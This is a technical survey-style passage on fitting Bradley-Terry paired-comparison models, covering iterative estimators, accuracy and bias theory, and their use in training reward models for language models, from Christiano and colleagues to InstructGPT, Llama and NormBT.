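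The statistician John Whelan proposed four requirements for a prior in this model, which are listed in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026). The prior should treat all items alike, treat wins and losses alike, have a finite total probability, and keep the same form when an item is removed. Independent normal priors meet all four requirements, as does a family of logistic priors that includes Newman's. The flat prior fails the third because its total probability is infinite.

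### Zermelo's iteration

When a finite maximum exists, the slope of the log-likelihood there is zero. The slope with respect to item $i$'s score is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_i} = w_i - \sum_{j} n_{ij}\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j},$$

where $w_i$ is the item's number of wins and $n_{ij}$ the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$. The sum is the number of wins that the model expects, so at the estimate every item's expected wins equal its actual wins.

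These equations rarely have a solution in closed form, because each one contains the strengths of several items. Zermelo solved them by repetition. Taking $\gamma_i$ out of the sum and dividing gives

$$\gamma_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(\gamma_i + \gamma_j)}.$$

Start with any positive strengths, put them into the right-hand side, and use the results as the next set of strengths.

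In the three-item example, the win totals are 22, 15 and 8, and each pair met 15 times. If all strengths start at 1, every denominator is $15/2 + 15/2 = 15$, and the new strengths are 22/15, 15/15 and 8/15, or 2.75 : 1.88 : 1. This first pass raises the log-likelihood from −31.19 to −26.95, close to the maximum of −26.60. The strengths approach their limit of 4 : 2 : 1 more slowly, reaching 3.50 : 2.04 : 1 after the second pass and 3.76 : 2.03 : 1 after the third.

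Hunter explained why each pass raises the likelihood. The awkward terms in the log-likelihood are those of the form $-\log(\gamma_i + \gamma_j)$, which tie two strengths together. A logarithm never rises above its tangent, so for any positive $x$ and $y$,

$$-\log x \ge 1 - \log y - \frac{x}{y}.$$

Set $x$ to the unknown sum $\gamma_i + \gamma_j$ and $y$ to its current value. Replacing each awkward term by the right-hand side gives a simpler function that touches the log-likelihood at the current strengths and never exceeds it. In the simpler function, the part that involves $\gamma_i$ is

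$$w_i \log \gamma_i - \gamma_i \sum_j \frac{n_{ij}}{\gamma_i^{\text{old}} + \gamma_j^{\text{old}}}.$$

The part of the simpler function that involves one item's strength contains no other unknown strength, and Zermelo's update is the value that maximizes it. Whenever an update increases the simpler function, the log-likelihood increases by at least as much.

Hunter called such procedures MM algorithms, for minorization–maximization. He showed that if Ford's condition holds, Zermelo's iteration converges to the estimate from any starting point. He used the same construction to derive algorithms for models with ties, rankings and home advantage, some of which had previously lacked convergence proofs.

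Convergence can still be slow. Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou (2020), in *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models*, proved that Zermelo's iteration converges at the same rate, up to a constant factor, as gradient descent with the best fixed step size. Gradient descent simply moves the scores uphill in proportion to the slope above. (The Elo rating system in chess takes a similar step after each game.)

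### Newman's faster variant

Newman found a faster iteration by rearranging the same condition. Item $i$'s actual wins over $j$ minus its expected wins over $j$ come to $(w_{ij}\gamma_j - w_{ji}\gamma_i)/(\gamma_i + \gamma_j)$. Setting the sum over $j$ to zero and solving for the $\gamma_i$ that multiplies the losses gives

$$\gamma_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,\gamma_j/(\gamma_i + \gamma_j)}{\sum_j w_{ji}/(\gamma_i + \gamma_j)}.$$

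Newman's method updates the strengths one at a time and uses each new value immediately. In the example, starting from equal strengths, A moves to $11/4 = 2.75$. B's update uses that value and gives $8.67/5.17 \approx 1.68$. C's update uses both new values and gives $5.33/6.93 \approx 0.77$. Dividing by C's strength gives 3.58 : 2.18 : 1.

| Pass | Zermelo, all items at once | Newman, one item at a time |
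|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 : 1.88 : 1 | 3.58 : 2.18 : 1 |
| 2 | 3.50 : 2.04 : 1 | 4.06 : 1.98 : 1 |
| 3 | 3.76 : 2.03 : 1 | 3.99 : 2.00 : 1 |

The saving can be much larger than in this example, but it varies widely between datasets. On simulated tournaments with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Zermelo's iteration took 1,270 passes on average and Newman's took 12. On five real datasets without ties, Newman's needed between 3.4 and 41 times fewer passes. In Newman's iteration, an unbeaten item has a denominator of zero, so its strength becomes infinite at the first update. In Zermelo's, the strength keeps growing but stays finite, which makes the problem harder to notice.

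For a few items, Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the log-likelihood, is usually even faster. The computation per pass grows with the cube of the number of items, so the method becomes impractical for large problems. The R package described in *Bradley-Terry Models in R* instead fits the model as a logistic regression, using general statistical software.

Newman's method must update one item at a time. Suppose A has beaten B 8–2, so the correct ratio of their strengths is 4 : 1. Newman's formula reduces to $\gamma_A^{\text{new}} = 4\gamma_B$ and $\gamma_B^{\text{new}} = \gamma_A/4$. If both items start at 1 and change simultaneously, the ratio jumps to 16 : 1, returns to 1 : 1, and keeps alternating forever. If A changes first and B then uses A's new strength, the ratio is 4 : 1 after one pass.

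Newman's convergence proof covered only sequential updates. In July 2026, Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, examined both versions. They measured the convergence factor, which is the fraction of the remaining error that survives each pass once the strengths are close to the answer. A factor below 1 means that the iteration converges. In simulations with 500 items, moderately spread strengths and 100 comparisons of each linked pair, they found these factors:

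| Comparison graph | Zermelo, sequential | Newman, simultaneous | Newman, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly connected | 0.849 | 0.376 | 0.149 |
| Two clusters | 0.910 | 0.837 | 0.707 |
| Nearly bipartite | 0.836 | 0.829 | 0.128 |

At a factor of 0.849, reducing the error a millionfold takes about 84 passes. At 0.149 it takes about eight.

A bipartite graph has two groups of items and comparisons only between the groups. For example, students attempt exam questions, and each answer counts as a win for the student or the question. On such a graph the factor for simultaneous updates was 1, so the iteration made no progress, as in the example with two items. Han and colleagues also placed 20 items in a circle, where each item beat only the next. Ford's condition holds there, but simultaneous updates moved away from the answer. They proved that sequential updates always converge once they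 start close enough to the answer.

Fang and colleagues, whose survey shares two authors with the July analysis, warn that simultaneous updates may also diverge on nearly bipartite graphs. In the simulations above, these updates converged, but hardly faster than Zermelo's iteration. The evidence that Newman's variant is the fastest of its family is still mostly experimental, because the proof covers only idealized results on bipartite graphs, with the items updated in a suitable order.

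Another method estimates the strengths without maximizing the likelihood, using the share of time a random walk spends on each item. The walk moves from item $i$ to item $j$ at a rate equal to the proportion of their comparisons that $j$ won. If the model is correct and the walk visits items in proportion to their strengths, the flow from $i$ to $j$ is $\gamma_i\gamma_j/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)$. The flow from $j$ to $i$ is the same, so the share of time spent on each item is stable. In the example, the shares for A, B and C are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. With real data, the estimate usually differs slightly from the maximum likelihood estimate. Fang and colleagues report that a two-step version with suitable weights can be as accurate in large samples.

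### How much one comparison reveals

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak. If a small change in the scores makes the results much less probable, the data locate the scores precisely. For a single pair with score gap $g$ and win probability $p = \sigma(g)$,

$$-\frac{d^2}{dg^2}\log \sigma(g) = p(1-p),$$

and a loss gives the same value. This is the Fisher information that one comparison carries about the gap. It is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.09 for a pair that splits 90–10. After $n$ independent comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap is approximately

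$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

With 100 comparisons, the standard error of the estimated score difference is 0.20 for an even pair and 0.33 for a 90–10 pair. The 90–10 pair would need about 278 comparisons to reach 0.20, and a 99–1 pair about 2,500. Lopsided pairs give a more precise estimate of the win rate, with a standard error of 3 percentage points at 90–10 and 5 for an even pair. Their score difference is less precise because $\sigma$ is so flat at extreme win rates that a small error in the rate becomes a large error in the score.

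Researchers can therefore choose each new pair according to what earlier results have left uncertain. Jayasinghe and colleagues tested such rules in simulations. A rule based on pairwise entropy, a measure of the uncertainty about each pair, recovered the ranking best when noise was low or moderate. At the highest noise level, a rule that aimed to separate the items' estimated scores gave better rankings. However, the usual accuracy formulas may not apply when earlier results determine which pairs judges see. Jayasinghe and colleagues also cite a warning by Tom Bramley, a researcher in educational assessment, that choosing essays for comparison adaptively can inflate measures of reliability.

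### Connections between items

With more than two items, comparisons of other pairs also help to estimate a gap. If judges compare A with B and B with C, the results provide information about the gap between A and C even if no judge compares those two directly. In large samples, the variance of the estimated gap between two items is approximately the electrical resistance between them in a network where each compared pair is joined by a wire with conductance $n_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$.

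In the three-item example, the direct comparisons of A with C have a conductance of $15 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 2.4$. The route through B is two wires in series, each of conductance 3.33, which adds 1.67. The total is 4.07, so the estimated gap between A and C has a variance of $1/4.07 \approx 0.25$ and a standard error of about 0.50. The direct comparisons alone would have given a standard error of 0.65. An approximate 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.41 to 2.36. The interval for A and B runs from −0.21 to 1.59, which includes zero, so the 45 comparisons do not establish at this level that A is better than B.

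The standard error of a single score depends on where the analyst sets the zero. If C's score is fixed at zero, C's standard error is zero, and A's standard error is that of the gap between A and C. The standard error of a gap between two scores is the same wherever the zero is set.

Estimates of the gap between two items are less accurate when only a long chain of comparisons links them, because resistances in a chain add up. If 11 equally strong items form a chain, with 100 comparisons between each pair of neighbours, the standard error is 0.20 for the gap between neighbours and 0.63 for the gap between the two ends. Bottlenecks reduce accuracy even more. If only four comparisons link two large groups, they provide at most $4 \times 0.25 = 1$ unit of information about the gap between the groups. The standard error of the gap between any two items in different groups is then at least 1,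 however many comparisons take place inside the groups. With a standard error of 1, the 95% interval for two items with equal estimated scores would run from a 12% to an 88% chance of winning.

Professional men's tennis has a mild version of this problem, because players meet mostly within their own generation. Fang and colleagues measured how easily several comparison graphs could be divided, using a quantity that is zero when a graph is already in separate pieces and rises as the graph gets harder to divide. It was 0.053 for tennis and 0.532 for the vervet monkeys. Bottlenecks also slow computation. Vojnovic and colleagues found that the convergence rate of the basic algorithms depends crucially on a similar measure, the algebraic connectivity.

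### Accuracy with many items

If the list of items is fixed and the comparison graph is connected, repeating every scheduled comparison enough times brings the estimate as close to the true scores as desired. The chance of an infinite estimate also approaches zero. Han and colleagues give a bound on this chance, which is below 0.13% for ten items whose strengths differ by at most a factor of four, with at least 50 comparisons of each scheduled pair.

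That argument fails when new items keep arriving, because the number of unknown scores grows along with the data. Uniform consistency is the stronger property that the largest error among all the scores still tends to zero as the number of items grows. If it holds, and the true scores are far enough apart, the estimated ranking is also correct.

As Fang and colleagues recount, Gordon Simons and Yi-Ching Yao proved in 1999 that it does hold when judges compare every pair. They also proved that the error in each score approximately follows a normal distribution (asymptotic normality), which justifies the usual confidence intervals. Comparing every pair takes a lot of work, however, since 10,000 items form about 50 million pairs.

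Later work reduced the number of pairs that must be compared. It usually assumes that each possible pair enters the comparison graph at random with probability $p_n$, where $n$ is the number of items. In 2020 Ruijian Han and others proved uniform consistency when $p_n$ is at least of order $(\log n)^3/n$. Yuxin Chen and others had shown in 2019 that order $(\log n)/n$ is enough for the penalized estimate, and Pinhan Chen and others showed the same for the plain estimate in 2022. Below that level a random graph is likely to leave some items with no comparisons, so no method could lower the requirement substantially further. For 10,000 items, ignoring constant factors, the average number of opponents per item is 9,999 in a full tournament, 781 under the 2020 condition and about 9 under the weaker one.

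Proofs of this kind must account for every item's results affecting every other item's estimate. The later work did this by removing one item at a time and re-estimating the others without it. These new scores do not depend on the removed item's results but stay close to the original scores, which makes the error in that item's score easier to isolate.

Normality took longer to prove. One proof that reached the minimal density $(\log n)/n$ required at least $(n \log n)^2$ repeated comparisons of each linked pair, which is more than eight billion for 10,000 items. In 2023 Chao Gao and others removed the need for such repetition by using an argument that leaves out two items at a time, provided that $p_n$ is at least of order $1/n$ times a power of $\log n$. In 2025 Han and Xu proved normality for fixed graphs instead of random ones, and allowed some items to have many more comparisons than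 others as long as the imbalance is limited. Their result also covers the Plackett-Luce model for rankings.

These theorems assume that the Bradley-Terry model is true and that the choice of pairs does not depend on the items' strengths. Fang and colleagues still list a general theory for uneven graphs as an open problem. In education, a meta-analysis of 101 sets of comparisons, cited by Jayasinghe and colleagues, suggested that about ten comparisons per piece of work usually give a reliable scale. Reliable here means that assessors agreed with each other, which does not show that the scale is correct.

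### Bias in small samples

Even when the model is true, the maximum likelihood estimate is not centred on the right answer in small samples. Suppose that A's true chance of beating B is 0.8, so the true gap is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, and judges compare them ten times. The estimate is the log-odds of the observed win rate. The log-odds curve bends upwards above one half, so a win rate that is too high by some amount changes the estimate more than a win rate that is too low by the same amount. To first order, the bias after $n$ comparisons is

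$$\frac{2p - 1}{2n\,p(1-p)} = \frac{0.6}{2 \times 10 \times 0.16} \approx 0.19.$$

The error is outward, away from zero, so it exaggerates the difference between the items. At 100 comparisons it falls to about 0.02.

With only ten comparisons, the formula ignores a more serious problem, which is that the estimate can be infinite. This happens when A wins all ten, which has probability $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$, so the exact average of the estimate is infinite too. If we discard those cases, the average of the remaining estimates is 1.36, slightly below the true value. Whether the estimate looks biased away from zero therefore depends on how the analyst treats a perfect record.

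The statistician David Firth proposed a correction in 1993 that adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the Fisher information to the log-likelihood. For two items it amounts to adding half a win to each side:

$$\hat g = \log \frac{k + \tfrac12}{n - k + \tfrac12},$$

where $k$ is A's number of wins. An 8–2 record gives 1.22 instead of 1.39, and a 10–0 record gives 3.04 instead of infinity. Averaged over all possible outcomes in this example, the corrected estimate is 1.375, only 0.01 below the true gap. Firth's correction is equivalent to using a Jeffreys prior, which according to Jayasinghe and colleagues fails at least one of Whelan's four requirements. It suits an analyst whose main concern is bias, but it does not represent a considered belief about the scores.

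Jingyan Wang, Nihar Shah and R. Ravi studied bias in a version of the estimate, often used by theorists, that restricts the scores to a range known to contain the true values. The restriction prevents infinite estimates but can bias the estimated gaps in the opposite direction, making them too small. Suppose two items are compared ten times, and the gap between their scores is known to be at most 1.39 and is in fact 1.39. Records of 9–1 and 10–0 both give an estimate of 1.39, while a 7–3 record still gives 0.85. The average estimate is 1.14, which is 0.24 too low. The bias is largest for the strongest items because their true scores lie nearest the limit.

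Their "stretched" estimator allows scores in a range wider by a constant factor than the true scores need. They proved that its bias shrinks faster as data accumulate, while its mean squared error still falls at the best possible rate. With only the ten comparisons in this example, the average estimate depends on the amount of stretching. Multiplying the limit by 1.5 gives an average of 1.40, almost exactly right, and doubling it gives 1.51, an outward bias of 0.12.

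## Reward models for language models, 2017 to the present

The accuracy theorems assume a fixed list of items that judges compare repeatedly. Developers of reward models have no such list, so they fit a neural network to the comparisons. Christiano and colleagues scaled this method up to deep reinforcement learning in 2017.

### Rewards for moments of behaviour

Christiano and colleagues needed a reward for every moment of an agent's behaviour, but they asked people to compare video clips one to two seconds long. They assumed that a clip's score is the sum of the rewards within it. If $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$ and $a_t$ is what it does, then

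$$P(\text{clip 1 beats clip 2}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r(o_t^1, a_t^1) - \sum_t r(o_t^2, a_t^2)\Big).$$

One comparison does not show which moment made a clip better, so the network has to learn this from many clips. Comparing single frames avoids this problem, but reaching the same results on the robot tasks then took significantly more comparisons.

The loss on one comparison was the cross-entropy,

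$$-\mu_1 \log P(\text{clip 1 beats clip 2}) - \mu_2 \log P(\text{clip 2 beats clip 1}).$$

If the person preferred clip 1, then $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$, and the loss is the usual negative log-likelihood. If the person called the clips equally good, then $\mu_1 = \mu_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}$, and the loss is smallest when the two scores are equal. Christiano and colleagues discarded pairs that the person could not compare.

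They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since people make some mistakes even when one clip is far better. With $g$ for the gap between the two scores, the probability becomes

$$0.9\,\sigma(g) + 0.05.$$

The predicted probability of either choice never falls below 5%, so one careless click adds at most $-\log 0.05 \approx 3.0$ to the loss. Without this floor, the amount it could add would have no upper limit. The assumption that some answers are random also changes the fitted scores. If one clip wins 90% of its comparisons with another, the estimated gap is 2.83 instead of 2.20, because random answers account for half of the upsets under the model.

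Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the rewards, so Christiano and colleagues shifted them to have a mean of zero. They also rescaled them to a constant standard deviation, which makes the later reinforcement learning easier to tune. Unlike the shift, the rescaling changes the win probabilities, so the difference between two normalized rewards no longer equals the log-odds that one is preferred to the other.

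A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. The timing of the comparisons also mattered. In the video game Pong, a reward model trained only on early clips sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. The early clips contained too little of the behaviour the agent later discovered.

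### From clips to text

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They gave each text a single reward, so they no longer needed to add up moments. People chose the best of four texts, which spread the time spent reading the prompt over more responses. If the person chose text $b$, the loss was

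$$-\log \frac{e^{r(x, y_b)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{4} e^{r(x, y_i)}}.$$

This model is McFadden's multinomial logit, with a neural network replacing his formula for the scores. It therefore relies on Luce's axiom, so near-copies among the four texts can distort the scores.

Five thousand choices were enough to train changes of style, such as making a story's continuation more cheerful. People preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 86% of the time. Models trained on 60,000 choices about summaries mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The judgements were also noisy. On four-way choices, where random agreement would be 25%, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with the hired labelers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries of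 Reddit posts.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to pairwise comparisons and put more effort into training and supervising the labelers. They answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often labelers agreed with the researchers. This rate reached 77%, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The released dataset contains 64,832 comparisons. People preferred summaries from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred those from a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the rewards so that the human-written summaries had an average score of zero.

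Researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained reward models for open-ended conversation in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Their crowdworkers could indicate how strong each preference was. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest grade and gave the rest equal weight as plain wins and losses. They checked whether $\sigma(g)$ predicted how often the higher-scoring response won on new comparisons. The predictions were very accurate for a model trained only on helpfulness and slightly too low for one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

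That is good evidence for the logistic curve, but only for responses similar to the training data and for pairs on which the crowdworkers had a clear preference. It is also limited to those crowdworkers' preferences, and they agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. When both responses had high scores, the model picked the preferred response less often, partly because such pairs tend to be close and partly because the data contained few excellent responses.

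A comparison between two responses cannot show that both are bad. When DeepMind trained its chatbot Sparrow, it let raters mark every option as bad (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). The loss then included a "phantom" option with a fixed score of zero. Treating that option as the winner pushes the scores of the bad responses below zero, so a negative score indicates a bad response.

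### Ranking four to nine responses

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. To collect comparisons faster, they asked labelers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts.

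Ouyang and colleagues (2022) found that when they shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, a single pass through it made the reward model overfit, learning details of the training comparisons that did not help it predict new ones. When nine responses are ranked, each belongs to eight pairs, which are scattered through the shuffled dataset, so one pass can train the network on the same text eight times. A response ranked first wins all eight comparisons, and the network can reduce its loss by memorizing that response. Ziegler and colleagues had already limited training to one pass to avoid overfitting, but that limit does not prevent this repetition when the pairs are shuffled.

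Ouyang and colleagues fixed this by keeping all pairs from one prompt together in a single batch. The network scores each response once, and the program combines the losses of all the pairs before it updates the parameters:

$$\text{loss for one prompt} = -\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big).$$

The division gives every prompt the same weight. Without it, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four. The new arrangement took much less computation and predicted held-out comparisons much better.

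The 36 results are still not independent, because a ranking cannot contain a cycle. If the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, each pair taken alone follows the Bradley-Terry model, so the dependence does not bias the scores in large samples. But it makes the usual standard errors too small, because they are calculated as if the pairs were independent.

The size of this error is easy to calculate when all the responses are equally good. In a random ranking of $K$ responses, the number that any one of them beats has variance $(K^2-1)/12$. With independent comparisons it would be $(K-1)/4$. The ratio of the two is $(K+1)/3$, and the variance of the estimated gaps grows by the same factor:

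| Responses ranked | Pairs | Independent comparisons giving the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 15 | 6.4 |
| 9 | 36 | 10.8 |

A ranking of nine responses therefore gives about as much information as 11 independent comparisons, and the true standard errors are 1.8 times the usual ones. The Plackett-Luce likelihood for the whole ranking would use the same data somewhat more efficiently.

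Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for their largest policy, which had 175 billion, because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. To test whether the reward models had learned only the tastes of particular labelers, they divided the labelers into five groups and trained on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the preferences of labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of the preferences of labelers in the remaining group. The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. At that rate of agreement, a model that makes the same prediction for everyone can be at most about 73% accurate if disagreement is concentrated in some pairs, and at most about 84% accurate if it is spread evenly across all of them.

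### How much each comparison changes the network

During training, each comparison changes the network in proportion to the gradient of its loss. Write $g = r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)$ for the gap in favour of the chosen response. The derivative of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so

$$\frac{d}{dg}\big[-\log \sigma(g)\big] = -\frac{\sigma(g)\,(1 - \sigma(g))}{\sigma(g)} = -(1 - \sigma(g)).$$

The size of the gradient is the probability that the model gave to the wrong result:

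| Gap $g$ | Probability of the observed result | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | −0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | −0.12 |

The negative sign means that widening the gap reduces the loss. The gradient's size approaches its maximum of 1 when the model confidently ranks a pair in the opposite order to the label. It is only half that for pairs with similar scores, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) places the largest gradients there. Large gradients on misranked pairs help to correct real mistakes, but they also give the most influence to pairs that a labeler got wrong and the model had right.

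The network has no parameter called $g$, however. For its actual parameters $\theta$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{loss} = -(1 - \sigma(g))\,\big(\nabla_\theta r(x, y_c) - \nabla_\theta r(x, y_r)\big).$$

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, examined the second factor. The last layer of a typical reward model computes $r = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is a long list of numbers representing the prompt and response inside the network. The gradient of $r$ with respect to the weights $w$ is simply $h$. For this layer, the size of the whole gradient is therefore exactly

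$$(1 - \sigma(g))\,\lVert h_c - h_r \rVert,$$

where the second factor is the distance between the two responses' representations. Suppose a pair with very different responses has a distance of 10, and a pair with nearly identical responses has a distance of 1. If the model ranks the first pair correctly with a gap of 2, the gradient is 1.19. If it ranks the second pair wrongly with a gap of −2, the gradient is only 0.88. The correct prediction changes the last layer more than the mistake does.

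For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues could derive only an upper bound on the gradient, under a smoothness assumption, so they measured the gradient directly. Among pairs with nearly the same gap, it rose with distance. This matters most for reasoning and code, where two answers can be identical except for a single error. In RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and gradients.

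Their correction, called NormBT, multiplies the loss on each pair by

$$\frac{\text{recent average distance}}{\lVert h_c - h_r \rVert},$$

and treats this weight as a constant when computing the gradient. A pair at half the average distance counts double. The weight is the same whichever response won, so it would not change the best fit if the network could reproduce the true preference probabilities exactly. When the network cannot, the weights influence which pairs it fits well.

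Xie and colleagues tested NormBT with two small language models and two datasets of 80,000 comparisons. The table gives percentages of correct choices on RewardBench:

| Language model and dataset | Reasoning, usual loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Overall, usual loss | Overall, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 77.0 |
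| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3B, Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 81.5 |

Reasoning improved by 5.3 points on average, and the overall score by 1.2 to 1.7 points. The Llama model trained on the Skywork data lost 2.2 points on ordinary chat. Comparing each distance with a recent average was also essential, because the scale of the representations drifts during training. Without it, the Gemma model's overall score on Unified-Feedback fell to 67.8, well below its score with the usual loss. The account of the gradient is convincing, but the gains were measured on models of two and three billion parameters and may not carry over to much larger ones.

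*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) attributes a related problem, poor generalization to new inputs, to wide variation in the size of the representations. It proposes a penalty that keeps the rewards in each batch centred on zero. In Xie and colleagues' tests, this penalty left the Gemma model's overall score almost unchanged, at 72.2.

### Margins and soft labels

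The usual loss ignores how strongly people preferred one response. Meta's developers tried to use this information in *Llama 2* (2023) by subtracting a margin $m$ from the gap:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) - m\big).$$

The larger of the two versions tested used a margin of 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". With a larger margin, the chosen response had to score further above the rejected one to achieve the same loss. The margin made the reward model more accurate on clearly different responses, and larger margins helped more.

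A margin changes what the scores mean. At equal scores and a margin of 1, the expression inside the logarithm gives each response a 27% chance of winning. In the model with ties that P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper proposed in 1967, the remaining 46% is the chance of a tie. In preference data without ties, the margin instead widens the gaps between fitted scores. If A beats B two times in three and every comparison has a margin of 1, the fitted gap is 1.20 instead of 0.69. Applying $\sigma$ to 1.20 would predict a 77% win rate.

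*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta removed the margin for its next model because the margin helped less as the dataset grew. For some prompts, Meta instead got extra information about quality by having annotators edit the chosen response to improve it. This gave a ranking of three responses, edited first, then chosen, then rejected.

*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) proposes adjusting margins according to the reward model's own confidence instead of human grades, which saves the cost of annotation. *ResponseRank* (2025) replaces numerical margins with rankings. It orders the comparisons within a group from the strongest preference to the weakest and applies the Plackett-Luce model to their score gaps, with an extra entry fixed at zero. If a group contains only one comparison, the probability that its gap $g$ ranks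 above zero is $e^g/(e^g + 1) = \sigma(g)$, so the loss reduces to the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Developers can therefore mix comparisons that have a strength signal with those that do not.

Soft labels deal with doubtful results by splitting each comparison between the two outcomes, as Christiano and colleagues did for ties. Label smoothing applies a small split to every comparison. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each win counts as nine-tenths of a win and one-tenth of a loss:

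$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(g) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-g).$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap $g$ is $\sigma(g) - (1 - \varepsilon)$, which is zero at $g = 2.20$ when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The estimated gap is therefore finite even when one response wins every comparison.

Label smoothing and the assumption of 10% random answers may look interchangeable, since both allow for errors in the data, but they change the scores in opposite directions. Suppose A wins 80% of a large number of comparisons, which gives a gap of 1.39 under the ordinary model. Label smoothing reduces the gap to 1.05, because it adds artificial upsets. Assuming 10% random answers increases it to 1.61, because it explains some of the observed upsets away. Neither difference disappears with more data. The two methods also respond differently to pairs that the model gets badly wrong:

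| Gap $g$ | Usual loss | 10% random answers | Margin of 1 | Smoothing of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.08 |

The entries show how strongly one comparison pushes the gap upwards. Under the assumption that some answers are random, a comparison that contradicts the model by 6 points has almost no effect, because it is probably one of the random ones. Under label smoothing, the same comparison keeps nearly its full influence, and training shrinks gaps wider than 2.20.

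In Xie and colleagues' experiments with the Unified-Feedback data, label smoothing lowered the overall RewardBench score from 72.3 to 70.0 for the Gemma model and from 75.2 to 74.4 for the Llama model. Including a margin in the loss lowered both scores by about one point, possibly because the margin labels were noisy. These experiments give little reason to prefer either modification to the ordinary likelihood.

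### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The Bradley-Terry loss was still the standard way to train a reward model that outputs a single score when *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* appeared in October 2026. The guide describes reward models with 350 million to 70 billion parameters, and says the larger ones generally generalize better to new data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes the Bradley-Terry model's usefulness to its simple loss and regards the model as only a local approximation to how people give feedback. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives one remedy for the limits of a single score, which is to train the network with separate outputs for helpfulness, safety and accuracy.

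Much of the work on open reward models, which anyone can download, has gone into improving training data. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives Skywork-Reward and InternLM2-Reward as examples of this approach, with the Bradley-Terry loss as a standard component. But progress is hard to measure because training data can overlap with benchmarks. The Skywork team published a second version of its dataset to remove overlap with RewardBench. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 93.8% on RewardBench but only 56.6% on the human preference part of another benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), where guessing would score about 50%.

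Some newer reward models output a distribution of ratings instead of one number. The ordinal probabilistic reward model (OPRM) takes up the idea of random utilities. It treats a response's quality as uncertain and calculates the chance that the chosen response's quality exceeds the rejected one's. With Gumbel distributions of a fixed shape, this is the Bradley-Terry model. OPRM instead allows any distribution over a finite set of ratings, taken from the probabilities that the language model assigns to the ratings as words:

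$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r \mid x) = \sum_{s} p(s \mid x, y_c) \sum_{t < s} p(t \mid x, y_r).$$

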